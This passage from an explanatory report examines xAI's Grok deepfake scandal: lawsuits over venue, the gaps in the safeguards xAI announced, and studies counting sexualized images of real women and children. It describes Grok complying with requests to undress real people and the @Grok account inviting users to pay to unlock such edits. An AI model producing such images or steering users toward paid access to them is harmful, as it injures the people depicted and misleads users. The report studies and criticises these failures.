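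Virginia also rejects the company's account of the cause. Its complaint alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia still has to prove that motive.

xAI has also resisted a law that makes the provider responsible. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" technology from 1 August 2026, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect and argued that it restricts too much lawful speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its signing and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. The judge's main reasons did not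 depend on whether the user or the provider should answer for an image.

### xAI and Ashley St. Clair in court

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleged that Grok had altered real photos of her, including childhood photos, to show her naked and in other sexual contexts. She said she had asked xAI publicly and privately to remove the images, and that it had failed to do so.

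xAI moved the case to federal court and almost immediately sued her in Texas. It accused her of breaching its terms of service, which require users to bring disputes there. St. Clair called the countersuit "really just ridiculous" in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking*. Her case was about pictures that other people had made of her, she argued, and had nothing to do with her own use of the platform. She also lost her verified status on X and her share of its advertising revenue.

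xAI cited St. Clair's messages asking Grok to delete the images as evidence that she had accepted its terms. One message, sent after Grok edited a photo that showed her toddler's backpack, read "REMOVE IT!!!" Barry Murphy, an X Safety employee, supported xAI's argument in an affidavit. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, replied that her client had written under duress, because asking Grok was the only quick way to get a picture taken down. Goldberg added that users could have made the same pictures even if St. Clair had never used an xAI product. According to Belanger, xAI updated its terms the day after St. Clair gave notice that she would sue.

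This goes much further than the "bad actors" argument, in which xAI used its terms against people who had asked for the images. Here xAI used its terms against a woman shown in the images, on the ground that she had asked for their removal.

The argument was about where the case should be heard, and xAI has done well on that question against St. Clair. The New York judge, Andrew L. Carter Jr., denied her request for immediate relief in January but ordered the company to explain why he should not grant an injunction. He also asked why the case should not be moved to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's own suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*.

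By July the New York court had decided to transfer her case. The judge refused to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, Mealey’s reported in *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Judge Reed O'Connor, who is hearing that suit, has owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company, and ethics experts have raised concerns about conflicts of interest in his handling of cases involving X.

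California judges have been less receptive to the same tactic. On 13 August a federal judge in San Jose refused to move a privacy lawsuit against xAI to Texas. She found that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen gave the user clear enough notice of the terms to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. In a San Jose case over deepfakes, the plaintiffs objected that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens it relied on. One of them had opened his account in March 2009, under terms with no clause binding him to later versions, KQED reported. In September a California federal judge declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

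None of these rulings on venue decided whether xAI or its users are responsible for the pictures, but they affect how hard it is for a victim to get a court to decide that. The later terms from SpaceXSI send disputes to courts in Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas, and to arbitration if a judge finds that clause unenforceable. Those terms would not apply to Bonta if he sued to enforce California's laws, because the state would not be suing as a Grok user.

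## The safeguards xAI announced and what they left out

X published the main safeguards in a single post on 14 January 2026. xAI and X Corp. described others only later, to Canada's privacy regulator and in a Dutch lawsuit. These descriptions differ on which services the safeguards covered. The difference matters most for paying subscribers, who could use all of the services.

### Where a safeguard can act

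A company can use four kinds of safeguards to try to stop an image generator from producing prohibited images. It can add written instructions to every request, which developers can change within hours but models do not always follow. It can train the model to refuse, which takes longer. The third and fourth are classifiers, separate programs that sort content into categories such as nudity. One can check the user's words and any uploaded photo before the model generates an image, and another can check the image before the user sees it.

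Checking the finished picture helps because the result does not depend on how the user phrased the request. But a classifier cannot detect whether the person in the picture consented, and xAI and X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining that consent. Without it, they can only use broad rules, such as refusing all revealing pictures of real people. Software can apply such a rule more easily to an uploaded photo than to a typed description, because with a description it must first work out whether the person is real.

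Platforms also compare images with databases of known CSAM. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, explained that this misses pictures AI has just edited, because they are not in any database.

xAI has disclosed little about its own system. It told the Canadian regulator that it filtered prompts and outputs, used classifiers that look for keywords such as "child", moderated content and checked images against lists of known CSAM. It had these safeguards before the scandal. Either the images of December and January got past the filters, or xAI had not set the filters to block them.

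xAI later told the regulator that it had refined its classifiers and become better at recognizing minors and requests to remove or alter clothing. It was also testing a system that would consider the context of a prompt. But it gave no figures on how well its measures worked in standalone Grok. The November statement from SpaceXSI, which described checks on every prompt and every image, has the same weakness, since a company can check every image and still apply a lenient standard.

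### The first limit on public replies

xAI introduced the subscriber limit of 8 or 9 January without a normal company announcement. Users learned of it from the @Grok account's replies, which invited them to pay $8 and "unlock these features". Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, criticized news outlets for again treating the chatbot as a company spokesperson. The replies were also misleading, because the limit applied only to requests that tagged the account.

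When a Reuters reporter asked the account to put him in a bikini, it replied that the tool was for paying subscribers, according to RNZ (2026). His request failed because he had not paid, not because a rule prohibited the picture.

xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had introduced such a rule on the same day, 8 January, by stopping the @Grok account from responding to requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. If that rule had worked immediately, subscribers would never have had exclusive access to these edits. But The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* described the images as having slowed, not stopped, after the subscriber limit. The Telegraph reported only on 13 January that Grok had begun censoring its responses to bikini requests. For several days, then, some subscribers could probably still get edits that the account refused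 to everyone else.

### The post of 14 January

Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, reproduced the main text of the post from X's Safety account. It contained three restrictions:

- **The edit block.** X had taken technical measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing" through the @Grok account. The restriction applied to "all users, including paid subscribers".
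- **The subscriber limit.** Only paid subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account. This confirmed what the account had been telling users since the previous week.
- **The geoblock.** X now blocked all users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This applied to the Grok account and to "Grok in X", the chatbot tab.

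If the edit block already applies everywhere, it is not obvious what the geoblock adds. The Record found it unclear which capability X was preventing and which it was only geoblocking. "Editing" probably means changing an existing photo, while "generate" also includes making a new picture from text. On that reading, X blocked the @Grok account everywhere from editing photos to put real people in bikinis, but restricted new pictures, and pictures from the Grok tab, only where they were illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives the same interpretation.

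Other outlets read the post differently. Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, that the ban on edits itself applied only where such edits are illegal. X attached no such condition to the edit block, so the first reading fits the post better.

The post left three important gaps.

xAI did not mention standalone Grok, which also processed requests from the "Edit image" button, when it announced the edit block and the geoblock. xAI did promise a geoblock for the Grok app, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, but that would still allow the images wherever they were legal.

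Pictures made from text alone are not edits. Even on the @Grok account, the published text restricted them only through the geoblock.

X also did not say which jurisdictions the geoblock covered, so Californians could not tell whether it applied to them. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult is usually legal in California, which suggests that it did not. On 15 January the Associated Press generated pictures of people in bikinis on a free account based in the state. That is consistent with California not being covered but does not settle the question, because free users could no longer make images through the @Grok account and the AP had been checking the "Edit image" button and standalone Grok. Musk's principle that Grok obeys the laws of each "country or state" would let xAI treat California separately, but it does not show that xAI did so.

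### The broader rules that xAI described later

xAI gave the Canadian regulator a wider account of what it did on 14 January. It said that it had applied the @Grok account's measures against sexualized deepfakes to the Grok tab and standalone Grok that day, for all users, including X Premium subscribers.

The companies gave a different date in Amsterdam, where Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had sued them. In a letter of 6 March, quoted in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), their lawyers wrote that safeguards against images of real people in revealing attire had applied "globally" since "at least 20 January 2026". The letter covered the Grok tab, the chatbot at grok.com and the @Grok account. Bonta had given xAI until the same day, 20 January, to confirm what it was doing, but the quoted passages don't link the safeguards to his deadline.

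If the lawyers were right, most of the gaps had closed within a week. A worldwide rule would protect Californians whether or not the picture was illegal in California, and the lawyers' wording was broad enough to include pictures made from text. But the judge noted that the companies' description seemed to omit the standalone app. The judge also found their position on CSAM contradictory, because they said it was impossible to generate with Grok while arguing that nobody could technically guarantee 100 percent compliance.

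The companies had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited. xAI meant the rule to apply "globally," but reporters and Offlimits still obtained sexualized images of real people after the dates the companies gave.

| Access point | Type of user | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Without X Premium | No image generation or editing | 8 or 9 January |
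| @Grok account | All, including subscribers | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Announced 14 January; xAI told Canada it acted on 8 January |
| @Grok account and Grok tab in X | All, including subscribers | No images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar attire where illegal | 14 January |
| Grok app | All | Similar geoblock, promised by xAI | January |
| Grok tab in X and standalone Grok | All, including X Premium subscribers | No sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people | 14 January, according to xAI's account to Canada |
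| @Grok account, Grok tab and grok.com chatbot | All, worldwide | Restrictions on images of real people in revealing attire | By 20 January, according to the companies' lawyers |
| Standalone Grok, Imagine tab | Without a paid plan | No images or videos | By 19 March |
| Standalone Grok, Chat tab | Without a paid plan | Limited number of images | By June, according to xAI's account to Canada |

### Removing images and suspending accounts

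X also promised to act after users had made illegal images. On 3 January, it said they would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to Michigan Public (2026). In the 14 January post, X claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. This covers more than illegal material, but X did not define "unwanted". A woman might reasonably apply the word to a bikini edit that is legal in California.

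X Corp. later told the Canadian regulator that it and xAI had searched for violating content from 28 December and again in early January. It said it had suspended users for "repeated or egregious" violations and reported some to the police. It issued stricter internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January but did not explain what had changed. By 6 March, it had removed 126 posts that users in Canada had reported and it had identified as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

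xAI told the regulator that it had no reliable way to produce a similar breakdown of harmful images for standalone Grok. This is a serious weakness because there is usually nobody to report a picture made in a subscriber's private session, whereas on X the person shown or anyone else who sees it can. xAI therefore has to stop the picture before or just after Grok makes it. The company later began checking social media sites for violating content, but this can help only if the user posts the picture.

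X also gave people a limited way to protect their own photos. In March, users noticed a new setting in the upload menu of X's iOS app that stopped Grok from modifying a picture, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. Neither X nor xAI had announced it. Weatherbed (2026) pointed out in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos* that the setting blocked only requests that tagged the @Grok account. Only the person uploading a photo can turn the setting on, so it doesn't protect a woman whose picture someone else posts.

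### The March restriction on Grok Imagine

Around 20 March, users without a subscription complained that Grok Imagine had stopped working. CTech could not tell at first whether this was a technical fault or a new policy, and noted that paying users were also complaining about lower quotas. An xAI employee then confirmed that the tool was for paying users "in the near term", according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). The Canadian findings are better evidence because they include confirmation of the ban from xAI itself.

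It is less clear which subscription people needed. LatestLY reported that free users saw a prompt to buy SuperGrok, while CTech quoted a user who thought X Premium was also enough.

xAI also gave different reasons to different audiences. The public explanation was growth in the number of users, and Musk had said earlier that free access was temporary. To the Canadian regulator, xAI presented the same change as one of its measures to prevent violating content. Both could be true, since fewer users means lower computing costs and fewer people who can abuse the tool. But the public explanation suggests that xAI might have restricted the tool even without the scandal, so the change is weak evidence of a safety policy.

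### Whether charging makes users accountable

X said it limited the @Grok account to subscribers so that people who abused it to break the law or X's policies "can be held accountable". *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) described the change as restricting the feature to people who had provided full account and payment details. In Amsterdam, the companies argued that people could no longer use the account to generate images anonymously.

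Limiting image generation to paying users had some merit as a safeguard. A payment record can help the police or a victim's lawyer identify a person using a false name, and some people will not make a request they know can be traced to them. The limit also excluded the large majority of users, who had no subscription.

But xAI had relied on similar reasoning before the scandal. In a privacy assessment it gave the Canadian regulator, xAI said it limited how much people could do without logging in so that bad actors would be more likely to use "a verifiable Grok User account", which it could ban. It rated the risk from occasional sexualized deepfakes as "low". Then large numbers of logged-in users asked for these pictures in public, under their own account names. A credit card identifies somebody better than an account name does, but the January requests suggest that many users were not worried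 about being identified.

Holding a user accountable also requires a rule that the user has broken. If a subscriber made an ordinary bikini edit of an adult in California, knowing the subscriber's name would usually not help a prosecutor. Any punishment would also come after the woman in the photo had been harmed. A critic quoted in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public called X's focus on users an "attempt to abdicate responsibility", because the image would not exist without the company's tool.

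Siddiqui and colleagues reported that other critics accused xAI of making money from abuse. The criticism is strongest for the days between the subscriber limit and the edit block, when a user who asked for a bikini edit got an invitation to pay and had reason to think paying would get them the picture. There is no public figure for how many people subscribed for this purpose, so the critics are right about the offer but cannot show how much xAI earned from it.

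After 14 January, X's stated policy was that even subscribers could not get these edits from the @Grok account. Since March, however, people have needed a subscription to use Grok Imagine, including for whatever adult content it allows. A company using payment as a safeguard would also need strict checks on what subscribers make. Without those checks, requiring payment mainly reduces the number of people who can misuse the tool, and the company collects fees from those who still can.

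### The sexual content that xAI allows

xAI permits some sexual content on purpose. Adarsh (2025), in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images*, described the "spicy" setting as a paid feature months before the scandal. In January 2026 Musk explained the rule for the United States: with the setting for adult content switched on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". He compared this to what an R-rated film can show.

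The rules for real people are stricter. xAI's acceptable use policy bans the sexualization of children and "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". The Canadian regulator noted that the companies' terms did not seem to formally prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who had consented. A bikini picture is also not obviously pornographic, which leaves a large gap in the policy. Before the edit block, xAI had apparently not published a clear rule against bikini edits, the most common request of the scandal.

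Siddiqui and colleagues traced the permissive approach to spring 2025. Weeks before Musk left his government post, xAI asked employees who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. After Musk returned, he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI soon released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion whose instructions included "You're always a little horny".

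By the summer of 2025, the company had also changed how it trained its models. Staff on several teams had originally skipped sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but one person who worked with the image generator was later told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. The same person often saw requests to "undress" somebody and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

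Two people said that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, though its job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons. After the scandal, the company advertised for more safety staff.

The waiver and Ani's instructions are strong evidence, because the Post obtained the documents. The 90 percent figure is much weaker evidence, because it is one anonymous person's estimate. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's requests for comment. The account shows that xAI decided to allow more sexual content while it was trying to attract users, but not that anybody at the company decided to let Grok undress real people.

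### Permitted content and failed safeguards

This distinction matters for judging any later test. If a subscriber uses the "spicy" setting to make a topless picture of an invented adult, Grok is working as xAI intended. People may object to that policy, but the picture does not show that a safeguard failed. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the January measures as restrictions on "Spicy Mode", but the main restrictions concerned real people, and X did not announce an end to adult content.

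xAI's rules prohibit sexual images of children and pornographic images of real people who have not consented, regardless of the service or date, so the safeguards have failed if Grok generates either.

How to interpret a bikini or underwear picture of a real adult depends on the date and the service. If the @Grok account made such an edit on 2 January, xAI probably had no effective rule against it. The same edit on 2 February would mean that the edit block had failed. If a subscriber in California made it in standalone Grok on 2 February, the 14 January post did not clearly prohibit it, but according to what xAI told Canada, it should have been impossible. Testers therefore need to record the date, service, account type and location, and whether the person was real.

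Allowing nudity only for imaginary adults also makes the safeguards harder to build. A company that bans all nudity only has to detect it, while xAI also has to decide whether the person is invented and whether they are an adult. The Amsterdam judge could not establish with certainty that an invented young woman or girl in a sexualized picture was a minor, though Offlimits put her age at about 14.

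## Counts of what Grok published on X

The @Grok account posts its images publicly, so researchers can collect them without help from X or xAI. Several did so during the surge around New Year, and another team collected images in February and March, when only subscribers could make them through the account.

### The surge around New Year

Copyleaks, which makes software to detect AI content, made one of the first estimates. It watched a stream of Grok's images on 31 December and saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this estimate "conservative", and later estimates were more than a hundred times higher.

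AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, published a much larger analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It examined 20,000 images that the account had posted from 25 December to 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model labeled each image and detected someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 53 percent of them. Of those people, 81 percent appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, but a check that small can be off by about ten percentage points, so it can only rule out large errors.

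About 2 percent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the girls were very young.

The 53 percent figure is based on what the pictures showed, not how users got them, so it includes people who were already wearing swimwear in the original photo and people Grok had invented. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. About 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post. A later AI Forensics brief described all 50,000 as requests for images and used the 95 percent figure as evidence that users were targeting women's photos. But Bouchaud had found only that "at least a quarter" of the posts were requests for images, and many of the others were ordinary questions. The wording of the image requests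 is better evidence that users were targeting women, because "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common words.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, to count all the images Grok posted there. The @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. The increase began on the day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, about a week after X added the "Edit image" button. This timing makes Musk's posts a more likely trigger than the button, but it doesn't prove that they caused the surge.

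The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the account's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

### The estimate of 3 million

The most widely quoted number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that the @Grok account posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified the sample with an AI tool and some manual review.

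According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the center counted a photorealistic image as sexualized if it showed any of these:

- a person in a sexual position, angle or situation
- a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing
- sexual fluids

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that 12,995 of the 20,000 images, or 65 percent, were sexualized by this definition. Scaled up to the account's whole output, that is 3,002,712 sexualized images. The center also found 101 sexualized images of people who were probably children, which scales up to about 23,000.

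If the labels are right, a random sample of 20,000 is large enough to make the 65 percent figure accurate to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters more than the sampling. The center did not look at users' requests, as Engadget noted, so its total combines edits of real photos with pictures that Grok made from text alone. The total also includes images of people in ordinary swimwear. MLex's headline, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), therefore went too far, because the center had not established how many of the images showed real people. The center also had not counted nude images separately.

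The center also found that 29 of the 101 pictures of children were still in public posts on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget reported that after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open the image.

### Why the hourly rates differ

Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported a lower rate from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg article. The five other leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour.

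Oh's number is lower than the center's because her total was smaller, not because she used a stricter definition. She classed 85 percent of Grok's images as sexualized, compared with the center's 65 percent. If that percentage and her hourly count describe the same set of images, she saw about 7,900 images of every kind an hour, while the center's total of 4.6 million works out to about 17,400 an hour.

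Oh's collection may have missed more than half of the account's output. She may also have picked a quiet day, but this is less likely, because X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January. The center stated its sample and definition, but the Bloomberg article did not explain how Oh collected or classified the images, so the center's estimate is the better guide to the scale.

The Times's estimate of 1.8 million works out at about 8,300 images an hour, but it covers only women, and the reporters meant it to be conservative. It is therefore compatible with the estimate of 3 million.

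### Who made the images after 9 January

AI Forensics continued to collect images after X restricted the @Grok account to subscribers. Its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that verified users had made 22 percent of the account's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. X accounts normally get the verified badge through a paid subscription, so the badge is a reasonable proxy for paying. Bouchaud told WIRED (*Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*) that only verified accounts had been able to generate images on X since 9 January.

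Subscribers were probably making more than their share of images even when the tool was free. The 22 percent is higher than the share of Grok's users who paid for any plan, which was at most 6 percent by SpaceX's later figures. The comparison is rough, because the 6 percent covers everyone who used Grok for anything.

The jump in subscribers' share of the images to virtually all does not mean that they made more images than before. If they had kept making images at the same rate while everyone else stopped, the account's total output would have fallen by 78 percent. Conger and colleagues reported that the limit reduced the number of images "significantly" but did not give a figure.

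### What caused the fall in revealing images

Of the images AI Forensics examined, about half of those from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those from 13–14 January. This is the only published before-and-after comparison by a single group, and it is good evidence that something reduced the share of revealing images. But AI Forensics does not give the January sample size in its brief.

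X announced the edit block on 14 January, after most of the fall had happened. The most likely cause of the fall is that xAI changed the software before announcing it. NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* reviewed the account's replies on the morning of 9 January and found that it had apparently "largely stopped" producing sexualized images of identifiable people. This fits xAI's statement to Canada's privacy regulator that it had introduced a rule against such images on 8 January.

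The subscriber limit is another possible cause, since subscribers might have wanted different pictures from other users. But this could explain the whole fall only if fewer than 10 percent of the images made by verified users before 9 January showed minimal attire, compared with about 65 percent of those made by other users. Nothing in the brief suggests such a gap. AI Forensics could test this by publishing the share of verified users' images that showed minimal attire before the limit.

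By then several governments had announced investigations and Musk had threatened consequences for illegal content, so some users may also have stopped asking or moved to standalone Grok, where nobody could see their requests. X was also removing posts, which researchers who collected images later could not count. These effects probably added to the fall, but they seem unlikely to have caused most of it within two weeks.

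Some of the fall may only reflect slightly more clothing in the images. Conger and colleagues reported that after the edit block, the @Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It is unclear whether Gemini would label a leotard as minimal attire.

AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". That is fair for the first few days after 9 January, but the group's figures suggest that by 13 January X or xAI had also restricted what subscribers could make. Bouchaud told WIRED that they appeared to have "pulled the plug" on the feature on X.

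### Sexualized edits in February and March

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), three researchers at Delft University of Technology, studied Grok's public replies on X from 19 February to 27 March, well after the edit block. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, they confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user asked Grok to sexualize somebody and Grok did so.

The researchers first asked X for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to study risks on large platforms, but X refused. They then set up ten accounts that visited the @Grok account's replies page at random times and saved the latest conversations, usually about 20 per visit. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

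They labeled the conversations in two stages:

1. **AI screening.** Qwen3.5, an open-source model that can interpret text and images, answered two questions about each conversation. Had the user explicitly asked for nonconsensual intimate imagery, such as nudity or explicit content of a real person? Did Grok's picture comply? The model answered yes to both for 2,643 conversations.
2. **Human review.** One person read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526. The team used only one reviewer so that fewer people would have to look at disturbing material.

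The confirmed cases make up 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those 57, the rate is 2.94 percent.

The human reviewer rejected more than 40 percent of what the model flagged. The earlier studies relied mostly on AI labels, so their counts may also be unreliable, although it is easier for a model to recognize a bikini than to judge what a user wanted.

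The true rate could be higher than 3 percent. Three of the researchers labeled a test set of 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged, and found that the model missed very few real cases. But they checked only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations that the model had cleared. If it had wrongly cleared one in a hundred, about 470 cases would be missing and the rate would be 4 percent. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures add uncertainty, because X or the users may have deleted the worst ones. Even if all of them had been sexualized edits, the rate would be below 6 percent.

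People also disagree about which pictures are intimate. The three researchers' agreement on the test set was about 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could not always tell whether a picture showed a real person, or whether an edit had made it more intimate.

### What users asked for and whom they targeted

Most of the confirmed requests were for edits to existing pictures. About 60 percent were for more revealing clothing, 54 percent for a sexualized outfit and 42 percent for removing clothing or otherwise exposing more skin. Others were for changing the person's pose, making fabric transparent or enlarging parts of the body. In 28 percent, users asked for a particular costume, often supplying a second picture for Grok to copy it from. Three quarters of the conversations fell into at least two of these categories.

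Only 5 percent asked for swimwear, which had been the typical request in early January. xAI may have blocked "bikini" and similar terms while other wordings still worked. The study cannot confirm this because it includes only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out users whose requests for bikini edits were refused.

For the same reason, 3 percent is not the failure rate of the edit block. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know how many such requests users made and how many Grok refused. The study shows that the block failed repeatedly throughout the five weeks it covered.

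Many of these costume edits, like most bikini edits, would be legal in California. The study does not give a number of nude images either, because its category for removing clothing includes everything from opening a shirt to full nudity.

Eighty-six percent of the conversations targeted one person. About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women, a reliable figure because the model's labels almost always matched the human ones. The named targets included Musk, and the most frequent were Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney, with 28 conversations each.

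The study classed 23 percent of targets as private individuals. This figure is much less reliable, because the model labeled people's public roles correctly only 52 percent of the time. The researchers consider it conservative, since the model probably put some private individuals in other categories. But the model also confused private individuals with content creators, so the figure could be too high or too low.

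### A few persistent users

Of the 19,998 users who got an image from Grok in the sample, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Most of them had only one, while the other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2 percent of the total. The nine most active users alone accounted for 309.

These figures probably understate how often the same people made requests, because the researchers saw only a sample of the account's replies. Someone who appears once in the sample may have made many other requests.

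Nine people had an average of 34 confirmed cases each, all requested in public, so they seem easy to suspend under X Corp.'s policy of suspending users for "repeated or egregious" violations. The paper does not record whether X later suspended them. Fontana and colleagues noted that action against repeat users could reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because 669 people with a single case would remain.

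### Whether the users were paying

The Delft paper does not record which users had a subscription. It notes only that the data were collected after X had restricted image generation to paid subscribers. Attributing the 1,526 cases to paying users is therefore an inference from that restriction.

The inference is strong because AI Forensics had found that virtually all of the account's images came from verified users once the rule took effect, and there is no sign that X relaxed the rule before 27 March. The share of conversations with images also fits. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok in late December asked for a picture, whereas only 2.5 percent of the conversations in the Delft sample contained one. This compares requests with results, but one would expect a large drop if most users could no longer get images.

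If the inference is right, the users were X Premium subscribers, because the @Grok account required that plan. This supports Bonta's complaint about paying subscribers, at least for public replies. The data begin on 19 February, two days after the interview in which he made the complaint. The data also weaken the argument that requiring payment deters misuse, because X probably already had the persistent users' payment details.

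The researchers could probably settle the question. They saved information about each post's author, and if that includes the verified badge, they could count how many of the 839 users had one.

### Why 53, 10 and 3 percent are not a trend

The three best-known percentages are 53, 10 and 3. The first two are roughly comparable, but the third measures something else, so the three don't show a single decline in sexualized images.

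| Study | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, from 525,000 images |
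| Oh, in The Star | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Anyone in minimal attire | Below 10%, sample size not stated |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests to sexualize a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

The Delft team counted only images of real people. If a user asked Grok to invent a woman on a beach and Grok drew her in a bikini, AI Forensics would count the picture but the Delft team would not. If a user asked Grok to move a fully dressed actress into a sexual position, only the Delft team would count the result. To count an image, the Delft team also required an explicit request and a human check.

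The share of revealing pictures could therefore have stayed just below 10 percent from mid-January to March, or risen, while the Delft method still produced 3 percent. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank, because they have no data from before the restrictions. To find out, somebody would have to apply one method to both periods, for example by running the Delft procedure on the images AI Forensics collected in December.

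Percentages also don't show the change in volume. If subscribers kept making images at their old rate after 9 January while the share showing minimal attire fell from 53 to 10 percent, the number of such images would have dropped by about 96 percent. The assumption about subscribers' rate is untested, but the number of these images probably fell by more than their share did.

### Images that nobody outside can count

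All the counts in the table leave out pictures that users made in the Grok tab or in standalone Grok and kept private. A fall in public images could therefore mean that Grok was making fewer images or that users had switched to making them privately.

Private use may have been more sexual. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, in some cases involving people who may have been minors. The brief does not explain how the group obtained the conversations, which may not be typical if they came from links that users chose to share.

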